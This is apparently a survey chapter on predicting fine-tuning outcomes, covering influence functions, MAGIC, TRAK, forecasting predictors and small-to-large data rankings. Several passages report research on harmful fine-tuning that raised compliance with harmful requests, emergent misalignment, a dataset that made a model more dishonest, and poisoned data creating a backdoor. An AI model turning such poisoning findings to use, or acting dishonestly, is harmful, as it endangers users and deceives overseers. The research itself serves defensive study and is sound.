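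If data chosen by a score trains a worse model than random data does, that is stronger evidence against the score than a tie would be. In the Tülu 2 pool, a model trained on the 326,000 examples with the highest perplexity scored 11 points lower than one trained on balanced random data.

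## Can influence estimates predict what a training set will do?

An influence estimate predicts how a particular output of a model would change if the developer left certain examples out of training. Measuring this change exactly requires training again without those examples, so testing each example in a dataset of 10,000 would take 10,000 runs. Influence methods try to estimate the change from one run or a few. Since 2025, the best of them has predicted the effect of small random deletions almost perfectly, but only when everything else about the training run stays the same. More widely used approximations, which need less compute, are much less accurate.

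### Removing one example

Suppose "training" means finding the number that fits 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the smallest average squared error. That number is their mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, a change of −2.

An influence function estimates this change without repeating the calculation. It measures how fast the result starts to change as the example's weight shrinks, and assumes that the change continues at the same rate until the weight reaches zero. For a dataset of *n* examples and some measurement *m* of the trained model, such as its loss on a test question, removing example *z* changes *m* by about

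$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

Here *θ* is the trained model's weights and *ℓ* is the loss on the example. Each entry of the gradient ∇*ℓ* is how fast the loss would rise if one weight increased slightly. Each example pushes the weights against its own gradient, and at the end of training the pushes from all the examples cancel out. Removing one example leaves a net push in the direction of its gradient.

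How far the weights then move depends on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian *H* is a table of how each entry of the average gradient changes as each weight changes. The weights must move further to balance the pushes again in directions where the loss curves only slightly than in directions where it curves sharply. Multiplying the push by the inverse of the Hessian gives the movement, and multiplying the movement by ∇*m* gives the change in the measurement.

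For the four numbers, the loss is half the squared error and the measurement is the result itself. The gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the estimate is −6/4 = −1.5. The true change, −2, is larger because the result changes faster as the 10 loses weight.

Removing both 3 and 10 leaves a mean of 1.5, a change of −2.5. The estimate for the 3 is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25, so the two estimates add up to −1.25, half the true change. The error is this large because the two values are half the data. The straight-line estimate should be much closer for removing one example in 10,000, provided the formula's other assumptions hold.

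The influence formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which usually isn't true of neural networks. Their loss has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching one. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, with about 49 billion billion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. EK-FAC approximates it layer by layer with products of smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled influence calculations up to models with as many as 52 billion parameters.

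The formula also needs the trained model's weights, so a developer cannot use it on a new dataset before training on that dataset. After one full training run, it can at best predict the effect of editing the dataset.

### Datamodels, TRAK and LESS

Researchers can also estimate the effects by training many models. *Datamodels* (2022) used image classifiers trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each test image, it fitted a linear function to predict how strongly a classifier trained on subset *S* would favor the correct label:

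$$\hat f(S) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Each training image *i* has a weight *w*, and the prediction for a subset is the sum of the weights of the images in it. On subsets not used to fit the weights, the predictions matched the true outcomes almost perfectly when each outcome was an average over 100 classifiers. A simple sum can therefore describe much of what training does, at least for random subsets of these photographs. But fitting the weights takes far too many training runs for a large language model.

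*TRAK* (2023) reduces the number of runs by computing the scores from gradients in a few trained models. A gradient has one number for each of the model's weights, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to compress it to a few thousand numbers. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, for a simplified class of models, that compressing gradients too much can make influential examples indistinguishable from unrelated ones.

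LESS, one of the selection methods that Xia and colleagues compared with random selection, also uses compressed gradients. It starts with a short LoRA run on a random sample of the data and saves several checkpoints (copies of the model during training). As Nayak and colleagues explain, it then measures the cosine similarity between the gradient of a query example from the target task and the update that the training algorithm would make for a candidate example. The candidate's score is the average of this similarity across the checkpoints. A high score means that training on the candidate should lower the loss on the query.

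Computing the gradients for *LESS* (2024) took 48 hours on one GPU, but selecting the data took less than a minute. Because LESS needs only a short training run on a sample of the data, it is closer to a forecast than the other methods are. However, it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the updates, so it can rank examples but doesn't predict how much the model will change.

### Testing the predictions by retraining

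The standard test of an influence method is the linear datamodeling score, which researchers compute in four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its loss on a test example.
3. Predict each loss by adding up the influence estimates for the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses, and average it over many test examples.

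*LoRIF* (2026) uses 100 subsets with half the data in each, which is impractical for the largest models.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (*Bergson*, 2026) tested four methods on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times and predicted its loss on 50 test passages.

| Method | How it estimates influence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Traces the effect of each example through every training step | 0.98 |
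| SOURCE | Divides training into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Uses only the final model, with approximate curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses only the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, found a similar gap on a larger model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, with LoRA on three instruction datasets. They removed random sets of 1% of the examples, retrained, and predicted the loss on MMLU questions. MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss well, whereas the other two methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

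MAGIC still makes a straight-line estimate, but it computes the slope exactly. It goes backward through the training run, loading the model's weights and the batch of examples at each step, and uses the chain rule to calculate how slightly increasing each example's weight would have changed the final loss. This works without a bowl-shaped loss, a training run that has converged, or inverting the Hessian. It requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, so some standard procedures need adjusting first.

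These results suggest that older methods scored poorly mainly because of their approximations, rather than because they used straight-line estimates. Straight-line estimates also have limits, since MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%.

For each outcome, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. An outcome can be an average, such as the mean loss over 200 test questions, so one calculation can cover a whole test. A developer who wants to predict both refusals and sycophancy would need two calculations.

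### Random differences between training runs

MAGIC's high scores also depend on repeating the training run exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom gave every retrained model the same starting weights and the same order of data. Their predictions are therefore about how one specific training run would have turned out with different data. A developer who retrains with a new random order gets a somewhat different model even from identical data.

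Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculated how much this randomness lowers the measured scores. Let *λ* be the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. If each outcome is an average over *R* runs, even a perfect predictor of the average outcome has a Pearson correlation of only

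$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

With random halves of the data, *λ* was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for GPT-2. The maximum score with one run per subset is therefore about 0.48 for the classifier and 0.85 for GPT-2. Five runs per subset raise the maximum for GPT-2 to 0.96. Vary and colleagues used five runs per subset, averaged EK-FAC's estimates over ten models, and got a score of 0.46 on GPT-2. That is better than the 0.26 in the table, though the setups differ. Randomness explains little of the gap between 0.46 and a perfect score of 1.

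Randomness between runs matters much more when the edit is small. If the effects of examples are additive, deleting a random 1% of them produces about 25 times less variance between subsets than deleting a random half. For GPT-2, this would raise *λ* to about 10 and lower the maximum correlation with one run to about 0.3. So even if MAGIC predicts a repeated run almost perfectly, it could still predict a single new run poorly. However, a change too small to distinguish from the random differences between runs may not matter much to the developer.

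*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting the whole range of models that a dataset can produce. In a small regression problem, the researchers found a training example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. An estimate of the average effect would rank this example as unimportant.

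Most of these tests remove examples at random, whereas developers usually remove examples because of their content. Quirke and colleagues tested a deliberate removal. They took a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data contained little dangerous biology, fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity-related text, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This shows that MAGIC found text that mattered, but not whether it predicted the size of the increase.

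### Why influence functions often disagree with retraining

Doubts about influence functions in deep networks predate most of this work. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimated and actual effects of the 40 training images that seemed most influential on a test image. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the Pearson correlation between the two was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 weights but 0.24 for ResNet-50, a far deeper network. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, it was below 0.15 for both test images tested.

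The estimates were also sensitive to the training recipe. Without weight decay, a common setting that penalizes large weights, the small network's correlation on MNIST fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

Some of the disagreement may come from the retraining itself. Basu and colleagues tested an example's influence by removing it and training their ImageNet model for two more passes, which mixed the effect of removing the example with the effect of training for longer. Removing one photograph among 1.2 million should hardly affect a model, but two more passes over all the data lowered the model's loss on one test image by 0.679.

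Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the result of retraining. This function starts from the finished model and raises the loss on the removed example while penalizing changes to the weights and to the predictions on the training data. They removed 20 random MNIST examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three versions of the true effect: retraining from the original starting weights, continued training from the finished model, and the proximal Bregman response function. The table shows Pearson correlations.

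| Network | Retraining from the start | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removed examples, the correlations in the first two columns are imprecise, but the contrast with the third is large. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are still useful for tasks such as finding mislabeled examples. In defending them, however, they concede the main objection to using them for forecasting, because a developer who edits the data and retrains gets the result in the first column.

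Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more favorable result. Under certain assumptions, if training goes on long enough, influence functions approach the result of tracing effects through the training steps, as MAGIC does. This holds even when the loss is not bowl-shaped. Fine-tuning runs are often short, which may be one reason EK-FAC and MAGIC scored so differently on GPT-2.

### Finding the harmful examples in a dataset

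Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most discouraging results on large language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with benign ones. The 20 examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 complied with from 0.24% to about 90%. For each harmful answer from the fine-tuned models, the researchers checked whether the training example with the highest estimated influence was one of the 20.

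When the dataset had 20 benign examples, three influence methods were right at least 92% of the time for Llama 2. With 230 benign examples, they were right 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, less often than a random choice would be (8%). For Mistral, they were right 10% to 21% of the time. Choosing the training example with the most similar activations was right 98% of the time for Llama 2 and 96% for Mistral.

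This is strong evidence against those three methods, which did not include EK-FAC or MAGIC. But the test favors methods that measure similarity, because the test prompts and the 20 examples were all harmful requests. Side effects can come from data that does not resemble the behavior it causes, as with the business-skills dataset that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Comparing activations might not find the responsible examples in such a case. Li and colleagues also did not retrain without the top-ranked examples, so they tested whether each method could find the expected category of data, not whether it could predict the effect of removing that data.

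An influence method that predicts the results of retraining may not find the relevant training examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence methods identified those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. This is not necessarily an error, because models can learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still learned phrases like "a beautiful five days" from related constructions after researchers had removed every direct example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that matching noisy retraining results does not guarantee that a method will find the relevant documents.

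Influence methods have had some success with emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow data such as insecure code. Computing a gradient requires a numerical outcome that varies smoothly with the model's weights, and an LLM judge's verdict does not vary this way. Quirke and colleagues describe a workaround in which the developer samples several answers to a prompt, has a judge score them, and measures how training examples affect the probability of high-scoring answers relative to low-scoring ones.

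A 2025 study by Jaburi and others used influence estimates to find the data behind emergent misalignment. Removing that data reduced the misalignment about as much as removing the examples flagged by WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, and sometimes more. This is useful evidence because the researchers tested the estimates by removing data, but they started with a model that was already misaligned. A developer who doesn't know which behavior to look for can't trace it back to the training data.

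### When effects do not add up

All the methods above predict the effect of a group by adding up the effects of its members, which can give the wrong total even when each individual effect is exact. In the example with four numbers, removing the 10 alone changes the mean by −2 and removing the 3 alone changes it by 0.33. The sum is −1.67, but removing both changes the mean by −2.5.

Even with such errors, the predictions may be in the right order. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that summed estimates for many kinds of groups correlated well with the actual effects, even when the errors were large. They also showed mathematically that this correlation need not hold in general. Where it does hold, a developer could rank possible deletions without knowing how much each would change the model.

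Redundancy is a common cause of the errors. If two examples teach the same fact, removing either one changes little, but removing both may remove the fact from the model, so adding up their individual effects can underestimate their joint effect. The sum can also be an overestimate. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential even though adding both has about the same effect as adding one. Choosing the highest-scoring examples can therefore fill a dataset with copies. The paper's method lowers an example's score when its effect overlaps with those of examples already chosen.

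The effect of a training example can also depend on which other examples are in the set. Suppose a model needs two pieces of information to answer a question, and groups A and B of the training data each contain the first piece while C and D each contain the second. A model trained on A and C can answer the question, but one trained on A and B can't. Of the six possible pairs of groups, four work and two don't. Yet all four groups are equally useful on average, so adding up their scores gives the same prediction for every pair.

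*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) found that adding up the influence of separate groups of training data can poorly predict the result of training on them together. It divided the data into 8 groups in one experiment and 12 in another. Its linear predictions for combinations of groups had average Spearman correlations of 0.34 and 0.03 with the actual results. A predictor that included interaction terms did better in fine-tuning on facts. But 10,000 examples form about 50 million pairs, so nobody can measure every interaction by retraining.

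Interactions can also hide a safety problem. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can create a backdoor once clean, contrasting data is added. (A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.) Testing the poisoned data separately could therefore miss the problem, and so could any score that ignores the rest of the dataset. To have a chance of predicting the backdoor, a developer would have to analyze the complete mixture the model will train on.

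## Do the correlations hold across model families and sizes?

Most of the correlations described so far come from one or two base models, usually a Llama or a Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A developer using a different model needs to know whether the same datasets will help it, and whether results on a small model predict results on a large one. The same datasets tend to do well or badly across model families, but smaller differences between datasets depend on the model. Datasets often rank in much the same order on small models as on large ones, but most of the evidence for this comes from pretraining, and changing the learning rate can change the order.

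### The same ten datasets on ten models

Harada and colleagues made the broadest comparison of families, fine-tuning ten base models on the same ten datasets with the same procedure. The models come from about seven families, because three are versions of Llama 3 and two are versions of Mistral. All have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of size.

Each model's gains can be arranged in a table with a row for each dataset and a column for each benchmark. Correlations between these tables showed that they were broadly similar across models, and most similar within a model family. The main language of a model's pretraining made surprisingly little difference to this similarity.

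They then looked at how benchmarks and datasets were related within each table. Two benchmarks are related if the same datasets raise scores on both, as happens with two mathematics tests. Two datasets are related if they raise scores on the same benchmarks. The relations between benchmarks were much the same in every model, while the relations between datasets varied. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the test treated pairs of models as independent even though each model appears in nine pairs.

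So a gain on one mathematics test probably comes with a gain on another, whichever model a developer uses. But two datasets with interchangeable effects on Llama may have quite different effects on Qwen.

Two other results from the same experiments are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. Harada and colleagues stacked the ten tables and found that about five underlying patterns (principal components) accounted for over 90% of the variation in gains. With 12 benchmarks there can be at most 12 patterns, and finding only a few mainly shows that benchmark scores rise and fall together, not that a dataset affects different models similarly. They also mapped 757 fine-tuned models by the probabilities each assigned to a fixed set of test questions, and the models clustered by base model and hardly at all by training data. But the map describes each model as a whole rather than its change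 from the base model, so two models with the same base would be close together even if fine-tuning had affected them differently.

### Predicting individual runs with TuneAhead

Forecasting the result of a particular run takes much more than a correlation across ten datasets. Luo and colleagues tried to forecast individual runs by combining many of the statistics from earlier sections with signals from a probe run. They started with more than 50 candidate features and kept 24.

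Fourteen of the features describe the data. They include the number of examples, text length, the ratio of output to input length, near-duplicates, the type-token ratio, output diversity and perplexity under the base model. The other ten come from the 100-step probe. They include the initial loss, the slope and variance of the loss curve, the size and consistency of the gradients, how much the loss rises after small random changes to the weights, and how much the model's score on an unrelated task drops during the probe.

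The predictor is LightGBM, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Luo and colleagues fitted it to LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict MMLU accuracy, averaged over three random seeds. They then collected fewer runs on two other models, 400 on Llama 3 8B and 450 on Qwen2 0.5B, and fitted a new predictor for each.

The strongest competitor was the method from *ProxyLM* (Anugraha, Winata and colleagues, 2024). It fine-tunes small models on the same data and uses their scores, along with features of the data, to predict the large model's score. The table shows root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

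| Predictor | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of the probe's loss | 7.43 | 10.46 | 10.41 |
| Perplexity | 6.58 | 10.01 | 9.37 |
| The 14 data features | 3.50 | – | – |
| The 10 probe features | 3.38 | – | – |
| Slope of the probe's loss curve | 3.33 | 7.33 | 7.47 |
| ProxyLM | 2.11 | 6.76 | 4.00 |
| All 24 features | 1.47 | 5.02 | 3.75 |

The data features predicted about as well as the probe features, and combining the two sets more than halved the error. The two seem to contain different information, since only the probe is affected by the learning rate and batch size. Oddly, the ten probe features together did slightly worse than the slope of the loss curve alone, even though that slope is one of the ten.

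The full method had the lowest error on all three models, followed by ProxyLM and then the slope of the loss curve. This ordering is the best evidence that the approach works for more than one family. But the full method's error was more than three times as large on Llama as on Qwen2.5, and on Qwen2 0.5B it was only a quarter of a point lower than ProxyLM's.

Luo and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the smaller collections of runs. That is plausible, but Llama could also be harder to predict. Refitting the Qwen2.5 predictor on only 400 of its runs would help distinguish the two explanations. Luo and colleagues do not claim that a predictor fitted on one model works unchanged on another, and they expect a substantially different model to need at least a small set of its own runs.

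A developer who must first complete 400 training runs on a new model saves compute only if they then choose among many more candidates. A company that fine-tunes the same model every day might do that, but a hospital that wants one clinical model would not.

### How failed runs raise the correlation

Perplexity alone had a correlation of 0.92 with the final score on Qwen2.5 and an R-squared of 0.85, which sounds excellent. Yet only a third of its forecasts came within 3 points. Both can be true because the scores varied so widely. By the definition of R-squared, the published figures imply their standard deviation *s*:

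$$0.85 = 1 - \frac{6.58^2}{s^2}, \qquad s = \frac{6.58}{\sqrt{0.15}} \approx 17$$

A standard deviation of 17 points is very large for models that all started from the same weights. One failed run scored 20.2% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while about 3% of the runs scored above 70%.

Failed runs like that one make a high correlation easy to get. Suppose half the runs fail and average 31%, the other half work and average 63%, and scores within each half have a standard deviation of 6.6 points. A predictor that only identifies whether a run failed, and guesses the average score for that group, has an error of 6.6 points and an R-squared of about 0.85. That matches the perplexity baseline, although this predictor cannot distinguish a good dataset from a mediocre one.

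Developers usually choose among datasets that would all produce a working model. The next table shows what each predictor's R-squared would be if the scores varied less but its error stayed the same.

| Predictor | Error | R-squared, scores spread by 17 points | Spread by 7 points | Spread by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6.58 | 0.85 | 0.12 | −3.8 |
| ProxyLM | 2.11 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
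| All 24 features | 1.47 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

These figures are only a guide, because the errors might also shrink if failed runs are the hardest to predict. They suggest that perplexity would not help in choosing among ten reasonable datasets, while the full method still could. Small differences in score are common in practice. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, Llama 3 8B models fine-tuned on five random samples from the same pool scored within 2.4 points of each other.

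The screening results also suggest that the best runs are hard to identify. With a pass mark of 55%, the full method selected 36% of the runs for full training, including 94.5% of those that would have passed, and almost every selected run was a success. With a pass mark of 70%, it selected 8.8% of the runs, including 84% of the successes. Only 2.9% of all runs were successes at that mark, so more than two-thirds of the selected runs would have failed.

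The R-squared values for Llama warrant more caution. ProxyLM and the full method both have an R-squared of 0.86 there, although their errors are 6.76 and 5.02 points, respectively. Forecasts of the same scores with such different errors cannot have the same R-squared under the paper's formula. The values instead match squared correlations, which don't change when every forecast is off by the same amount.

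### Held-out runs and held-out datasets

A predictor can also seem more accurate than it is when the test cases resemble the cases used to build it. Luo and colleagues started from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. They made many versions of these by sampling 500 to 25,000 examples, selecting subjects, adding up to 20% wrong labels, and having language models write similar examples. They combined these versions with three learning rates and three batch sizes. Then they split the runs at random, using 46% to fit the predictor, 28% for the final test, and the rest for validation and calibration.

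So they held out runs, and they describe no test in which they held out a whole dataset. If each version had nine runs, one for every combination of settings, a test run would have a 99% chance of sharing its dataset with at least one run used for fitting. Even if each version had only one run, the predictor could have been fitted to a run with 5,000 Alpaca examples and tested on one with 6,000, which it could predict correctly without capturing why Alpaca works.

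The published details also leave some doubt about which runs the test included. Luo and colleagues report 370 test runs, but every percentage in their main results fits 268 runs, and several are impossible with 370. For example, they report that 82.5% of the full method's forecasts came within 2 points. That matches 221 of 268 runs, but the closest possible figures with 370 are 82.4% (305 runs) and 82.7% (306 runs). The paper also lists learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00003, but its breakdown of the test results gives rates of 0.0002 and 0.0003. These discrepancies may be reporting errors, but they make it harder to judge how varied the test was.

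Anugraha and colleagues tested their predictors in two ways, which gives a rough idea of how much a random split can understate prediction error. In one test they split the results at random, and in the other they left out every result for one language and predicted those results from the rest. Most of their experiments concerned translation, with two multilingual models, M2M100 (1.2 billion parameters) and NLLB (1.3 billion). They measured translation quality with spBLEU, which scores the overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to recognize what a user is asking for in 51 languages. Prediction errors for that task are in percentage points of accuracy.

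| Model and data | Data and language features: random split | Language left out | With proxy scores added: random split | Language left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100, to and from English | 7.69 | 9.20 | 3.21 | 3.74 |
| NLLB, to and from English | 7.73 | 12.92 | 3.68 | 4.94 |
| M2M100, Indonesian languages | 2.45 | 7.83 | 2.41 | 3.73 |
| NLLB, Indonesian languages | 1.11 | 8.28 | 1.56 | 3.79 |
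| Llama 3 8B, user requests | 1.91 | 5.81 | 1.64 | 4.42 |

Every error in the table was larger for a language the predictor had not seen than on a random split. For NLLB on Indonesian languages, the better method also changed. On the random split, the features alone had an error of 1.11, compared with 1.56 with proxy scores. For an unseen language, the features alone had an error of 8.28, more than twice the error with proxy scores. The error of another predictor, which used a cubic formula, rose from 15.64 to 236.29, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

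With proxy scores, leaving out a language multiplied the errors in the table by 1.2 to 2.7. If leaving out a source dataset had the same effect on the full TuneAhead method, its error would rise from 1.47 points to between 1.7 and 4 points. The true figure could easily lie outside this range, because leaving out a dataset is different from leaving out a language. One could measure it directly by fitting the predictor on all runs except those that came from Dolly, then forecasting the Dolly runs.

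Anugraha and colleagues also tested their predictor across datasets, which is rarer. They fitted it on translation to and from English and applied it to the separate Indonesian collection. Adding proxy scores cut the error by a factor of 2.15 for M2M100 and 1.78 for NLLB, compared with the best earlier method. The small models' scores seem to contain information about new data that the data features lack.

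### Do small models rank datasets as large ones do?

ProxyLM assumes that data that helps a small model will also help a large one. In its experiments on recognizing user requests, models with 135 to 560 million parameters stood in for two 8-billion-parameter models. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM was a better proxy than the 560-million-parameter BLOOMZ, so similarity in size is not the only factor.

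Three papers from 2025 tested the assumption more systematically, but only in pretraining, where small and large models start from random weights and the datasets contain billions of tokens.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten kinds of data. For each size, they correlated the models' losses with those of the 760-million-parameter models trained on the same data. The losses of the 57-million-parameter models, which took 175 times less compute to train than the largest, correlated strongly with the largest models' losses on most of the six test sets. The losses of the smallest models, which took 370 times less compute, correlated strongly on four of the six but were less reliable on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

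A small model can be informative about a task without being good at it. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a passage, some small models did no better than guessing, but their losses tracked those of the large model. This is possible because the loss changes with even small shifts in the right answer's probability, while accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the wrong ones.

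The ten kinds of data were easier to rank because they differed so much. They included books, scientific articles, Wikipedia, files in a markup language, and web pages that Khaddaj and colleagues expected to do the most harm. Strong correlations across such varied data don't show that a small model can be used to choose between two similar filters for web text. Failed runs can similarly make a predictor of fine-tuning look more precise than it is.

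They also tested whether influence estimates carry over between model sizes, using TRAK on image classifiers. On ImageNet, estimates from the largest model had a linear datamodeling score of 0.21 for predicting that model's behavior, and estimates from models 1,000 times smaller scored 0.19. The smaller models' estimates were nearly as good, but even the largest model's were poor.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) set a harder task in *DataDecide* by using 25 collections of text, some of them close variants of one another. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds. They then measured how often a small model's results correctly predicted which of two collections would give the 1-billion-parameter models higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

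Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly identified the better collection in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 collections, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors matter little, because the measure counts a mistake between two almost equal collections the same as a mistake between a good one and a bad one. For the same compute, eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several small model sizes did no better than ranking the collections at one size.

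The results varied widely by benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, very small models could rank the collections with 100,000 times less compute than the large models needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even models close to the full size were little better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues explain that small models can predict the ranking on a benchmark when the collections' scores differ from each other by more than they vary between random seeds.

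Changing what was measured on the small models sometimes improved the predictions. On two coding benchmarks, the small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be informative, but the probability they gave to the correct solution predicted about 80% of the comparisons between large models. Using this probability did not work for two mathematics benchmarks.

### The learning rate can reverse the ranking

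Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every collection at a given model size, which is the usual way to make a comparison fair. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because a company would tune the settings for whichever dataset it chose. They compared DCLM, a web collection, with a version of it that had fewer repeated passages. The original produced the better small model at one common learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better at a slightly higher rate.

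They explain the reversal with a single training step. Let *g* be the gradient of the training loss, *v* the gradient of the loss on the test data, *H* the Hessian of the test loss and *η* the learning rate. One step changes the test loss by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx -\eta\, v^{\top} g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

The first term is larger when training moves the weights in a direction that helps on the test. The second term reduces this benefit when the loss curves upward along the way and the step overshoots. Suppose dataset A has values of 3 for *v*ᵀ*g* and 40 for *g*ᵀ*Hg*, and dataset B has 2 and 10. With a learning rate of 0.01, A looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.028, compared with about 0.020 for B. With a rate of 0.1, B looks better because it lowers the loss by 0.15, compared with 0.10 for A.

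The overshooting term almost vanishes when the learning rate is very small, so Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets with three model families (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) of 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and tuned the large models separately for each dataset. At the usual rates, the small models' ranking of the datasets had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the large models' ranking. At rates below 0.0001, the correlation was above 0.92. The method also worked across families, since the rankings from a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia had a correlation above 0.95.

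The choice of test may explain part of this success. The main outcome was the loss on the Pile, a large mixture of texts, and ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures made from the Pile. Training at a very low learning rate mostly shows how closely the training data resemble the test data, so it would easily rank those ten above ordinary web text. The average ranking on five question-answering benchmarks also improved, which is better evidence that the method finds useful data.

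### From pretraining to fine-tuning

The pretraining results make it plausible that small models can help to choose fine-tuning data, but there is reason to expect weaker agreement between model sizes than in pretraining. A small and a large base model have already learned different things, so the same examples can be new to one and redundant to the other. In a related result, Xu and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for most of their small models. A larger base model might have learned more from the 27B model.

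Fine-tuning also often repeats the data several times. Wang and colleagues tested only single-pass training and note that repetition makes a small trial harder to design. A very low learning rate would leave a fine-tuned model almost unchanged, so the ranking would depend on how well the gradients of the training and test data align. LESS already measures this alignment in fine-tuning, and Nayak and colleagues found that it predicted the loss better than it predicted benchmark scores.

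There is little direct evidence on fine-tuning larger models. Li, Li and colleagues confirmed their result about varied vocabulary on Llama 2 70B, but most studies test models with no more than 9 billion parameters. All these results concern ordinary performance, and side effects may transfer between models differently.

### Which findings have held up?

No one seems to have systematically counted how often other researchers have replicated each correlation. The table gives a rougher tally of individual studies.

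| Statistic | Studies | Base models | Did the direction hold? | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Harada and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Luo and colleagues | About 20, from several families, 0.5–9B | Lower was usually better, but probably worse for four of Xu and colleagues' five models | New runs only |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | Li, Zhang and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Xia and colleagues; Ivison and colleagues | Mainly Llama and Qwen, 1.5–8B | No: it ranked teachers well but often lost to random choice | None |
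| Length of examples or responses | Harada and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; *OpenDataArena* | Several families, 1.5–9B | Usually positive, sometimes weak, negative for coding | None for length alone |
| Response length relative to prompt length | Necula and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | None |
| Similarity to the target task | Harada and colleagues; Chawla and colleagues; Liang and colleagues; Ivison and colleagues; Nayak and colleagues | Several families, from GPT-2 to 9B | Usually positive, from almost nothing to very strong | None for new datasets; selection often beat random choice |
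| Diversity of embeddings | Yang, Nan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Yes for most measures | Selection from the original pool only |
| Varied vocabulary in responses | Li, Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 8B | Yes, but in one family | None |
| Quality ratings | Cao and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; *OpenDataArena*; Liang and colleagues | Several families, 1.5–8B | No: it changed with the rating, subject and model | New data sources, with mixed results |
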